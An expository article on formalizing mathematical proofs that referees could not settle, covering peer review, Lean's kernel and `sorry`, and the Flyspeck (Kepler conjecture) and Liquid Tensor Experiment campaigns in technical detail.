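# Formalizing a proof that referees could not settle: the Kepler and liquid tensor campaigns, their cost, and their use for disputed AI outputs

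## Refereeing, formal proof and what each can check

A formal proof states every step in a language exact enough for a computer program to check. Mathematicians write ordinary published proofs in prose and symbols for other mathematicians, leave out what a trained reader can supply, and rely on a journal's referee and later readers to catch errors. Rewriting an ordinary proof as a formal one is called formalization. It takes a lot of work, and most published theorems are never formalized.

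In a few cases, mathematicians have mounted a formalization campaign, an organized effort to formalize one proof, because human reading had left its correctness in doubt. Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project (2003 to 2014) formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The Liquid Tensor Experiment (2020 to 2022) formalized the proof of a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The two campaigns are also useful precedents for AI systems, which now write proofs and programs that experts struggle to judge. They show what it takes to replace an expert's opinion with a mechanical check, and which disagreements can be settled that way.

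### What a referee does with a proof

An editor who receives a mathematics paper asks another mathematician, the referee, to advise on whether the proofs are correct and whether the result is important enough to publish. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen studied this process through 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports. The most prestigious journals often ask a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on importance first, and have someone else, often younger, check the proofs only if that opinion is favourable.

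Many of the interviewees said they do not read a paper line by line. A referee first gets the outline of the argument and then goes to the places where the difficulty must lie. One, given a 70-page paper on a well-known question, would open it at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing where the hard part must be. Referees also look closely at passages that seem suspicious, such as a lemma (an auxiliary result on the way to the main one) that seems too strong, a technique that ought to be too weak for the job, or a sudden drop in the level of detail. They accept the rest because it seems plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

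This is a sensible way to work, given how little time referees have. The interviewees said an average report takes eight to ten hours, though some remembered papers that took fifty hours or six weeks, and most papers get a single referee. The official rules don't require certainty either. The American Mathematical Society asks that the referee be "reasonably convinced", and the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Journals* leaves ultimate responsibility for correctness with the authors. But a surviving mistake is probably in a step that seemed obvious to the author, and a referee may well accept that step without checking it.

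Referees seldom find an outright error. More often they report a gap, a place where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. The author usually fills it, but occasionally the author cannot persuade the referee, the referee cannot identify a mistake, and the disagreement stays unresolved. Greiffenhagen describes an editor who asked for opinions on a paper and got no replies. The editor learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error. Errors that referees miss tend to surface later, when someone tries to use the result.

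Long papers make all of this harder, because referees must either spend more hours checking or take a larger share on trust. One report in the collection came from a referee who had spent several months on 53 pages, which the referee found surprisingly well written.

Proofs that rely on computer code raise a different problem for referees. A reader with enough time can repeat a written proof by following it, and several editors compared careful refereeing to rerunning an experiment. But reading does not repeat a step in which a program checked every case and found no exception. The referee has to trust the program, audit it or write another one. After a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ), mathematicians argued over whether it was a proof at all.

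Refereeing depends on a sense of plausibility, which unfamiliar methods undermine. Opening at page 37 works only for someone who has already tried the problem with the known tools. New tools also mean that fewer people can read the proof. One editor guessed that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could get through all the details. Hales's proof was very long and depended on computer calculation. Scholze's worry about his own proof had more to do with how hard the argument was to hold in one's head.

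### Formal proof from the ground up

A formal system has axioms, which its users accept without proof, and rules of inference, which determine what they may write next given what they have already written. For example, one rule lets anyone who has proved that every whole number has some property conclude that 7 has it, and another lets anyone who has proved that 7 has a property conclude that some whole number has it. Logicians call the first an elimination rule and the second an introduction rule. *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the textbook for the proof assistant Lean, explains both. A formal proof is a finite sequence of steps from the axioms to the theorem, each allowed by a rule. Checking the proof requires confirming that each step matches a rule, without judging whether the step is plausible.

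For serious mathematics, people produce these chains with a proof assistant rather than by hand. In this software, they state definitions and theorems, then build proofs with commands called tactics, each of which can fill in many small steps. Flyspeck used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The Liquid Tensor Experiment used Lean, as do the examples below.

A proof assistant's kernel is the small part that accepts or rejects each logical step. Every tactic in Lean has to produce a proof term, an explicit record of the whole argument, which the kernel checks. Lean's reference manual points out that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. If a tactic produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", named after N. G. de Bruijn, who worked on Automath,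 an early language for formal proofs. Under this criterion, a system can search for a proof in complicated ways, but it must express the result in a simple language that a small program can check. A kernel can have faults too, but a small one is easier to inspect, and outsiders can write independent checkers to verify the same proof.

Proof assistants come with libraries of theorems that users can cite, because no one could reach current research by starting from the axioms each time. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, held more than 200,000 theorems as of March 2026, according to a talk by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026, *Lean*).

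Lean also lets a user type `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it then provisionally treats the claim as true. According to Lean's manual, the editor can show a check mark beside a finished theorem even when an earlier result on which the theorem depends contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps because Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly. A complete proof should show at most three standard axioms: a form of the axiom of choice, a principle that equivalent statements are equal, and a principle for treating equivalent objects as one.

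### A small theorem, informally and in Lean

The claim that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short informal proof. Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

No referee would ask for more than that. In Lean it might look like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
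    IsEven (m + n) :=
  let ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  let ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines `n` as even if there exists (`∃`) some `k` with n = 2 × k. `Nat` stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement one can prove. The theorem takes two numbers, `m` and `n`, and two hypotheses, `hm` and `hn`, which are proofs that `m` and `n` are even. The claim, `IsEven (m + n)`, comes after the last colon of the theorem's header.

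The two `let` lines correspond to "m = 2a and n = 2b" in the prose. They unpack `hm` into a number `a` and a proof `ha` that m = 2 × a, and do the same for `hn`. The last line gives the number a + b and a proof that m + n = 2 × (a + b), as the definition requires for the sum. The tactic `rw`, short for rewrite, builds that proof. It replaces `m` with 2 × a and `n` with 2 × b, then expands the right-hand side with the distributive law, which Lean's library stores as `Nat.mul_add`, so that both sides are the same.

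The kernel receives a term with all of this spelled out. It computes which statement the term proves and compares it with the statement in the header. If the two match after definitions are unfolded and routine calculations are done, the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the author writes a × b instead of a + b in the last line, the equation to prove becomes m + n = 2 × (a × b), which is false when m and n are both 2. The tactic fails and Lean reports an error. This attempt never reaches the kernel, because the tactic produced no term to check. If somebody bypassed the tactics and sent the kernel a term that proved some other equation, the kernel would reject the term because it did not match the header. In a smaller example from de Moura, the claim that 3 is odd passes with k = 1, since 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, and fails with k = 2.

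Either way, Lean has rejected only one argument for the claim. The sum of two even numbers is still even, although the attempt with a × b failed. To show formally that a claim is false, one has to prove its negation. Likewise, a stalled formalization of a disputed theorem is not by itself evidence that the theorem is wrong.

### Validity, meaning and understanding

The definition could also be changed so that k ranges over fractions instead of whole numbers. Then 7 is even, because 7 = 2 × 3.5, and so is every other whole number. The proof needs only small adjustments, since the distributive law also holds for fractions, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The theorem is true and still named `even_add_even`, but it no longer establishes anything about even numbers.

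A reader of any formal proof therefore has three separate questions to settle:

- Validity: does the conclusion follow from the axioms?
- Meaning: does the formal statement, with every definition it depends on, say what people take the theorem to say?
- Understanding: does anyone grasp why the proof works?

A kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. This check can settle a dispute between an author who sees no gap and a referee who does, because the author of a formal proof must either fill the gap or leave a `sorry` that both can see.

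The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what was intended, but formalization does reduce the amount that people have to read. To know what the evenness theorem asserts, a reader needs the definition and the header but can skip the proof. When a proof runs to several hundred pages, this leaves far less to read. The reduction is smaller than it looks when the statement mentions sophisticated objects, because each has a definition that refers to further definitions, and an error can occur at any level. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how someone could exploit this by altering a definition so deep that no referee will examine it. Lean's manual lists human error in the theorem statement among the risks that remain even after its strictest procedure for checking a proof. De Moura calls the formal statement the "trust anchor" and thinks that reading it and confirming that it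 says what one meant will remain a human job.

There is more disagreement about whether formal proofs help readers understand the mathematics. Greiffenhagen quotes critics who find them "unreadable". De Moura holds nearly the opposite, that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary typeset paper because the reader can click on any term and see its definition. Both can be right, since a reader who clicks through can learn what each step says but may still have no idea why anybody would have thought of it or whether the method would work elsewhere. De Moura himself remarks that the Liquid Tensor team verified its proof without fully understanding it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, notes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim theorems before writing them up in a form that explains them.

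The kernel also can't judge importance, which is the referee's other job. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35. A referee can comment on all of these matters, though usually with some uncertainty. The kernel replaces one part of the referee's report, and does that part much more thoroughly than a person could in ten hours.

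### From four lines to a research proof

A team that wants to formalize a research proof usually starts by writing a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides the proof into lemmas, links each lemma to its formal version, and shows which lemmas depend on which. Once someone has written a lemma's formal statement, the `sorry` placeholder can stand in for its missing proof while others build on it. This lets people who have never met work on separate pieces. The Simons Foundation describes software engineers using a few free hours at the weekend to complete individual goals from a blueprint.

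The usual measure of how much formalization lengthens a proof is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. De Bruijn noticed that translating careful mathematics into Automath lengthened it by a factor of "something like 10 or 20", and that the ratio stayed constant as one went further into a book. If that holds in general, the length of a formal proof grows only in proportion to the length of the informal one.

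Freek Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* named the ratio of a formal text's size to that of its informal original and gave a way to measure it. He compressed the informal text's typesetting source and the formal file with the same program so that long variable names and blank space would not count. Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic came to 42 kilobytes and its Automath translation to 155, a factor of 3.7. The factor was 3.1 for a section of a paper on image processing and 4.1 for four pages from a handbook on continuous lattices.

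The factor varies widely, although people often quote four on the strength of such figures. Wiedijk's later web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, has entries from 0.44, for a page of number theory, to 8.8, for a piece of topological analysis. He suspects that results cluster around four because people pick texts that suit their system. Reader comments under the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* offer two further reports, though they are weak evidence. One reader reported factors of around 1,000 for some formal proofs about Turing machines, the idealized computers of complexity theory, where the bookkeeping is laborious. Another, with a different and largely AI-written library, thought that AI authorship had affected the size of the code more than the subject had.

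The factor also depends on how much the original author left out, so a terse paper scores worse than a detailed textbook on the same material. It measures the length of the text, which is a poor guide to labour because ten formal lines can take weeks to write if the library lacks a definition they need.

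## Deciding whether a proof needs formalization

Formalizing a research proof can take a team several years, so it makes sense to ask first why ordinary checking has failed. Some failures have a cheaper cure, and some disagreements would survive a formal proof. Four conditions are worth telling apart:

- Length and code have exhausted the referees. They can follow the argument but give up before the end. A clearer manuscript or a fresh team might be enough. Failing that, a formal proof moves the tedious part of the checking to a computer.
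- The author doubts the proof. Nobody has objected to it, but the author suspects that nobody else has read it closely. One careful reader could settle the matter, if the author can find one.
- Experts dispute a particular step. If the step is false, a counterexample is the quickest way to show it. If it is only unclear, somebody has to write it out in more detail. Formalization forces the author to do that, but an author who thinks the step is already clear may see no reason to start. The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, is of this kind.
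- The proof is too long for anyone to read. Extra referees are no help here. Somebody has to find a shorter proof or have a program check the existing one.

A proof can have both problems. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had a written part that exhausted its referees, and it also relied on code that nobody could read in full.

### A conjecture with a bad history

Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges is the tightest packing of equal spheres. It fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no packing on a regular lattice does better, but irregular arrangements are much harder to rule out. As Hales (2022) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, László Fejes Tóth devised the first detailed proof strategy in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer.

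Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, and in 1993 he published a version of about 100 pages in the *International Journal of Mathematics*. Hales replied in 1994 with explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work, which left the conjecture open. Hales remembers the research area as "toxic" for a few years, until the debate went his way. Most mathematicians rejected Hsiang's paper, but he stood by it.

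Hales did not need a proof assistant to refute a general claim, because a single counterexample is enough and other people can check it quickly. But the episode also showed that a journal could publish a faulty proof of the Kepler conjecture, which gave the next referees good reason to be careful.

### Twelve referees

In August 1998 Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the *Annals of Mathematics* invited them to submit it. They submitted 250 pages of mathematical argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data, according to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004), a report on a talk by Robert MacPherson, the editor in charge.

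The written part of the proof reduces an infinite problem to a finite one by showing that any counterexample would contain a ball whose neighbours form one of a limited number of patterns. Hales and Ferguson then used one program to list the patterns and another to rule them out one at a time with linear programs, which are optimization problems whose constraints are all linear. A third program proved the many nonlinear inequalities used in the rest of the argument.

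The proof used far more code than referees were used to. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts well over 50,000 lines for the calculations that Hales did himself, in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson did many of the calculations with a separate code base of 137,000 lines of C. For comparison, the paper cites a later proof of the four-colour theorem that used fewer than 3,000 lines.

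MacPherson assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. The journal had already published computer-assisted work, and its editors hoped that a complete check of such a famous result would build confidence in the method. The panel began in 1999 and did much of its work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

The referees needed to know whether the programs did what the argument required, and rerunning them would have shown only that they gave the same output twice. Since the referees could not inspect all the code, they ran consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic used to design the programs. The manuscript made this harder because it was a set of five papers, written more or less as lab reports while the calculations came in, with notation and definitions that changed between papers. MacPherson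 asked for a revision, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

By 2003 Fejes Tóth had reported that he was 99% certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it in the future either, because they "have run out of energy". He added that one could speculate whether a clearer manuscript would have led them to a definite answer. Hales says that the referees "became exhausted and quit". At a Royal Society meeting in October 2004, MacPherson said "We failed" of the attempt to verify the whole proof.

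The editors of the *Annals* originally planned to print the paper with a caveat but later dropped the caveat, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, a mathematics blog post. The journal published an abridged version. The full proof appeared in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, "without complete certification from the referees" (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*).

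### What "99% certain" covered

The journal editors' foreword to the 2006 publication, which Hales and colleagues quote in their 2009 paper, describes what the referees had established better than the percentage does. The referees had become strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct and led to computing problems of a manageable size. When they checked specific assertions in detail, they found them "essentially correct in every case tested". MacPherson said much the same at the Royal Society: "Everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said".

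The referees' 99% certainty covered the strategy, the reduction to a finite problem, and the assertions they had chosen to examine. They had not examined the other assertions or checked the code line by line. MacPherson borrowed the mathematician Ian Stewart's comparison of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory. Errors in a directory tend to be harder to notice than errors in a novel's plot, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. The foreword raises the same problem with inequalities that have "little internal structure".

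The figure was also an impression. Nobody had measured an error rate, and even a measured rate would not have been enough. Suppose the referees had checked 300 assertions at random and found them all correct. If 1% of all the assertions were false, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the referees could have said with some confidence that fewer than 1% were false. But the proof relies on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, and a rate just under 1% would allow nine false ones, any one of which might break the argument.

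The referees' confidence in the whole proof must therefore have rested largely on their understanding of why the method ought to work, and presumably on their expectation that any small errors could be repaired, rather than on sampling. Those are sensible grounds for believing a theorem, but I know of no way to turn them into a percentage.

Later work partly supported the referees' judgment. Thomas reported in 2004 that they had successfully checked the theoretical part and that the trouble was in the computer section. Then, while preparing a more detailed text for formalization, Hales's team found that the written proof assumed, without full justification, that it was enough to consider regions bounded by a simple polygon. They needed a substantial new argument to close the gap, and published it in 2009 with a list of mostly minor corrections. The referees' "99% certain" was therefore right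 if it meant that the approach worked, but wrong if it meant that the pages they had read contained no significant gap.

### The policy that came out of it

The *Annals* had previously asked teams of referees to check the computer sections of such papers thoroughly. After the Kepler review the editors lowered that expectation. In the statement that they still post on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, they agree to consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important mathematical theorems" and to have the human part refereed in the usual way. They warn that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees will look instead at how the authors have guarded against three kinds of mistake:

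- Round-off error, for example by using interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed upper and lower bound through every calculation.
- Programming error, for example by writing "surveyable" code, which an interested person can readily check, and by running consistency checks.
- Computer error, for example by repeating calculations.

Hales and Ferguson had already done much of this. They used interval arithmetic, and each implemented the algorithms separately so that they could compare results. It is harder to see how roughly 187,000 lines of code in several languages could count as surveyable.

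Thomas compares the new approach to how journals treat experiments. The editors accept a result if the authors have followed good practice, and they hope somebody else will prove it again by another method. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) ask for enough detail that experts can validate a proof and independent researchers can examine all the relevant calculations. The guidelines leave each research community to set its own standards.

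These rules are reasonable for a journal that has to decide what to print. They make checking possible but don't require anyone to do it, so an author who wants certainty needs another way to get it. Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, in what he later called "an effort to bypass the referees".

### An author who doubted his own proof

Despite his formidable reputation, Scholze was not sure that the written proof of his theorem with Clausen was right, so he asked for a formalization. He issued the challenge on 5 December 2020, on a blog run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. No journal had reached an impasse over the theorem.

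The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, in which Clausen and Scholze replace topological spaces, the standard setting for ideas such as continuity, with objects called condensed sets. They want condensed sets to become the new foundation for the subject. Scholze explained in *Liquid tensor experiment* that this aim is tenable only if condensed sets also work for real functional analysis, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces over the real numbers. The theorem shows that they do, so a large part of the programme would fail if it were false.

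Scholze worked out the proof in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he had all but one piece by Thursday and finished on Friday despite a hangover, because he did not think he could rebuild the argument in his mind after the weekend. He wrote it down in November. "It's some very convoluted thing with many moving parts", he told the magazine.

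The logical form of the argument makes it easy to get wrong. *The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Corfield, 2020) quotes Scholze's description of a hierarchy of constants that have to be chosen in exactly the right order. The central statement repeats the form "for all, there exists" three times, and Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. Order matters even in the simplest statement of this type. For every whole number there exists a larger one, but there does not exist a whole number larger than every other. In the longer statement, a small confusion about which constant may depend on which could make a true claim false without making it look suspicious.

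He also doubted that other people would catch a mistake. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew all of them had stopped before this proof, which he admitted was "not much fun". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Later authors would want to cite the theorem without going through its proof, so an error could survive for a long time.

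Scholze also distrusted a lack of objections because, he wrote, he had sometimes been very persuasive with wrong arguments. In the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he twice got full marks for an incorrect solution. Later, he had what seemed to be a complete proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a well-known problem in arithmetic geometry. It convinced some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

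Scholze also wanted the proof formalized because he thought this might be his most important theorem to date, although it had hardly any applications yet. For something so fundamental, he thought, "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He had also heard that the project was not completely out of reach. Apart from some general theory, the argument used mostly undergraduate mathematics, and the Lean community had already shown an interest in condensed sets.

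Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg who knew both Lean and condensed mathematics, was willing to lead the work, which he expected to take a year or more. He told Quanta Magazine he worried that he would announce after two years that the proof was fine, only to hear that everyone "already knew this" because Scholze had proved it. Before committing the time, he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze wrote his post in response.

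Commelin had his own interest, since a project with Scholze's name on it would be "an enormous boost for Lean", but his worry was fair. Scholze's reputation gave other mathematicians a reason to believe the theorem without reading the proof. This made Scholze uneasy, and only he could tell them that his authority was not enough.

### Questions to ask before starting

The decision depends partly on whether there is a written proof. Between July and November 2019, Scholze had an argument but nothing that anyone else could formalize. Even a published proof usually needs expanding first. If the expansion turns into a rewrite, the formal proof will confirm the theorem without showing that the original text was correct. This happened with Flyspeck, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot assert that the original proof is free of errors. The difference won't bother people who mainly want to know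 whether the theorem is true, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a particular author proved it.

Whether to formalize a disputed proof depends partly on whether the parties agree on the statement being proved. The Kepler conjecture is easy to state formally because it requires only points in space, the distances between them, and a count of how many fit inside a large ball. The theorem of Clausen and Scholze depends on several layers of recent definitions, so Commelin, Buzzard and Adam Topaz began by formalizing the statement alone. Commelin (2021) reported on this work on 20 January in *liquid tensor experiment*, a thread on the Lean community's discussion board, and wrote that he was now confident the project could succeed. If two sides cannot agree on a formal statement, because they read a definition differently or because one side rejects the other's version,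 a formal proof will settle only one side's version of the question.

It also helps to know whose mind a formal proof would change. *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) quotes a review, apparently of the *Annals* paper, saying that most of the mathematical community already considered Hales's whole proof correct. Others would not accept a computer's verification. The geometer Pierre Deligne said of computer-aided proofs, "I believe in a proof if I understand it", and a formal proof of half a million lines does not offer that kind of understanding. Some people also doubted that Flyspeck would ever finish. Hales welcomed them in a message that Scott (2008) forwarded in *Hersh on Flyspeck*, saying that more doubters would make success sweeter.

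Commelin's approach to this problem seems the best available. He found the person whose doubt mattered and got him to say publicly, before the work began, that a formal proof was worth having. In a dispute between two camps, the organizers could similarly ask the sceptics to say in advance which formal statement, once proved, would make them concede. If the sceptics refuse, the organizers find that out before spending years on the project.

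Finally, the decision depends on how much harm a remaining error could do. Many flaws do little lasting harm. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust, and the gap in Hales's text was of that sort. A flaw does more harm when it is fatal and other work depends on the result. One can roughly compare p × L with C, where p is the chance of a serious error, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and C is the cost of formalizing. In Scholze's case, a small p did not settle the matter because he expected L to grow with every paper that used the theorem as a black box. The comparison is only a guide, because p is usually somebody's impression and L depends on how people later use the theorem.

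The work required is the easiest of the three to estimate. In 2003 Hales expected Flyspeck to take about 20 work years, which is a lot of work for a theorem that most experts already believe. If formalization took much less work, it would be reasonable to formalize proofs that nobody seriously doubts, and this has begun to happen. Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians have accepted since the 1990s.

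## Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

Before the Flyspeck team could formally prove the Kepler conjecture, they had to settle exactly what it claims. People usually state it in terms of density, the share of space that the balls fill. Because the packing is infinite, one measures the share filled inside a large container and takes the limit as the container grows. Formalizing this requires definitions of volume and of the limit, and a rule for balls that cross the container's wall.

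### Counting centres instead of measuring volume

Hales and colleagues, in the official account of the project, avoid most of this by counting. They give every ball radius 1 and represent a packing by the set V of the balls' centres. Two such balls overlap only if their centres are less than 2 apart, so V is a packing if its points are all at least 2 apart. The conjecture is then that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres lie within distance r of the origin. *AnnouncingCompletion*, the message in which the Flyspeck team declared the work finished on 10 August 2014, gives the same statement as one short formula in HOL Light, in which `!` means "for all", `?` means "there exists", and `CARD` counts the points of a set.

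Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill about N/r³ of the container. Dividing the bound by r³ therefore limits the density to about π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as r grows. The term cr² accounts for the balls near the wall, whose number grows with the wall's area. The condition that r is at least 1 is needed because the bound shrinks to zero as r does, while a container centred on one of the points holds that point however small it is.

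Hales writes that the team "took pains to remove all mention of measure". Their proof uses volumes throughout, but the statement of the theorem uses only distance, counting and a few constants, so someone who only wants to know what was proved can ignore HOL Light's theory of integration. The team also proved a theorem to show that these basic terms mean what they should. For π, it shows that the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … differ from π/4 by no more than the next term. Hales adds that using a cubical container would have removed π from the statement as well, since a cube of side s can hold at most s³/(4√2) centres plus an error for the walls.

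By contrast, Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, an entry in a list of problems to be proved in Lean, states the conjecture as a single equation between the greatest possible density and π/√18, with density defined by volume. This statement is much shorter, but a reader has to look up more definitions to understand it. The page lists the problem as not yet solved in Lean.

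The HOL Light statement gives only an upper bound and does not include the easier fact that the grocers' pyramid attains it. Nor does it include uniqueness, which would be false because shifting the pyramid's layers gives infinitely many other packings with the same density. It also lets c depend on the packing. Hales cites an informal calculation that c = 24,373 works for every packing, but Flyspeck did not formalize it.

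### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

The proof starts by reducing the problem from an infinite packing to one ball and its near neighbours. To do this, one divides space into cells and tries to show that no ball has too little room. In the plane, one can use Voronoi cells, where each disc's cell consists of all the points closer to its centre than to any other centre. This fails in three dimensions, because twelve neighbours can surround a ball so that its Voronoi cell is a regular dodecahedron. The ball then fills about 75.5% of its cell, which is more than the 74% that Kepler conjectured as the maximum for the whole of space. This isn't a counterexample, because regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, but the division therefore has to balance crowded places against emptier ones nearby. Hales says that much of the effort went into designing a good division.

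With the division that Flyspeck finally used, the conjecture follows from a set of computer calculations and a bound on one small cluster, called the local annulus inequality. Around a ball of radius 1 at the origin, each other centre between 2 and 2.52 away gets a score that falls linearly from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52. Under the inequality, the total score is at most 12. In the grocers' pyramid, the total is exactly 12, because each ball touches twelve others, which score 1 each, and the next nearest centres are about 2.83 away. If 13 centres are between 2 and 2.52 away, the inequality implies that their average distance is at least 2.04. Only clusters of up to 15 centres need checking.

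Suppose some cluster breaks the inequality. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each neighbouring ball and a line between neighbours that are close together. The graph is planar because it fits on a sphere around the central ball without any lines crossing. Hales showed that the graph of such a cluster must satisfy a long list of conditions, and he calls a graph that satisfies them tame. One condition is that every face, a region enclosed by lines, has between three and six sides. Only finitely many tame graphs exist, so a computer can list them.

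The listing program starts with a polygon and keeps subdividing unfinished faces in every possible way, abandoning any branch that cannot lead to a tame graph. A later step will eliminate any unnecessary graphs on the list, but a missing graph might belong to a real counterexample that nobody examines. The formal proof therefore shows that the list is complete, meaning that every tame graph matches one of its entries up to relabelling. The program goes through about two billion graphs to produce the final list of 18,762.

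The next step is to show, for each graph, that no arrangement of balls could have that graph and still break the inequality. The distances and angles in such an arrangement would have to satisfy many nonlinear constraints, which are hard to solve, so the proof replaces them with linear ones. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with the constraints x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x². Then y ≥ 4, so x + y is at least 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. The linear version drops the constraint that y is the square of x. Dropping a constraint can only add solutions, so if the linear version has none, neither does the original. For about half of the graphs, the linear version was too loose to rule the graph out, and the team had to split the problem into cases, for example one where x ≤ a and one where x ≥ a. They ended up with 43,078 linear programs.

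Ordinary software can supply a short certificate that one of these systems has no solution, so HOL Light does not need to solve any of them. Another of the official account's examples is the system x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But since x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0, the left side is at least 8.52, so the system has no solution. HOL Light only has to multiply and add to confirm this, regardless of how the number 0.704 was found. A bug in the solver could therefore produce useless multipliers, but it could not make HOL Light accept a false theorem.

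The remaining computation proves about a thousand nonlinear inequalities about small configurations of balls. The other steps use these inequalities throughout. Each has at most six variables, which is a natural limit because a tetrahedron's six edge lengths determine it.

The team checked the proof in separate parts, using two proof assistants. They proved the text part and the linear programs in a single HOL Light session, which showed that the Kepler conjecture holds if the list of tame graphs is complete and the nonlinear inequalities are true. They proved the inequalities in many other HOL Light sessions. They proved the classification of tame graphs in Isabelle and copied its statement into HOL Light by hand.

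### Proving an inequality with intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers, so it can prove that an inequality holds at every point in a region. Testing individual points, even a million of them, could miss a failure somewhere in between. If one quantity lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, their sum lies between 4 and 6. The method rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so the resulting range always contains the true value.

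The official account gives the example of proving that x − arctan x is positive on the interval from 1 to 2. Over this interval arctan x lies between 0.785 and 1.108, so the difference lies between 1 − 1.108 = −0.108 and 2 − 0.785 = 1.215. Because that range includes negative numbers, the calculation doesn't prove that the function is positive. It treats the two occurrences of x as if they were unrelated, so for the lower bound it subtracts the arctangent of 2 from 1. For the same reason, interval arithmetic puts x − x somewhere between −1 and 1.

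Cutting the interval in half is enough here. For x between 1 and 1.5, the arctangent is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 0.017. For x between 1.5 and 2, the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392. Both lower bounds are positive, which proves the inequality. With six variables, though, halving every side of the domain produces 64 boxes, and halving again produces 4,096. Some of the Flyspeck inequalities would have needed an unmanageable number of boxes.

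Flyspeck used a better bound from Taylor's theorem. At the midpoint, 1.5, the function is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693. Its second derivative stays between −0.5 and −0.16 over the whole interval. No point is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function can differ from its midpoint value by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409. It is therefore at least 0.517 − 0.409 = 0.108 everywhere, and the calculation evaluates the arctangent only once.

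Slopes can also shrink the region that has to be checked. The slope of this function, 1 − 1/(1 + x²), is positive on the interval, so the smallest value is at x = 1 and only that point needs checking. In six dimensions, the same reasoning reduces a box to one of its faces, which removes a variable.

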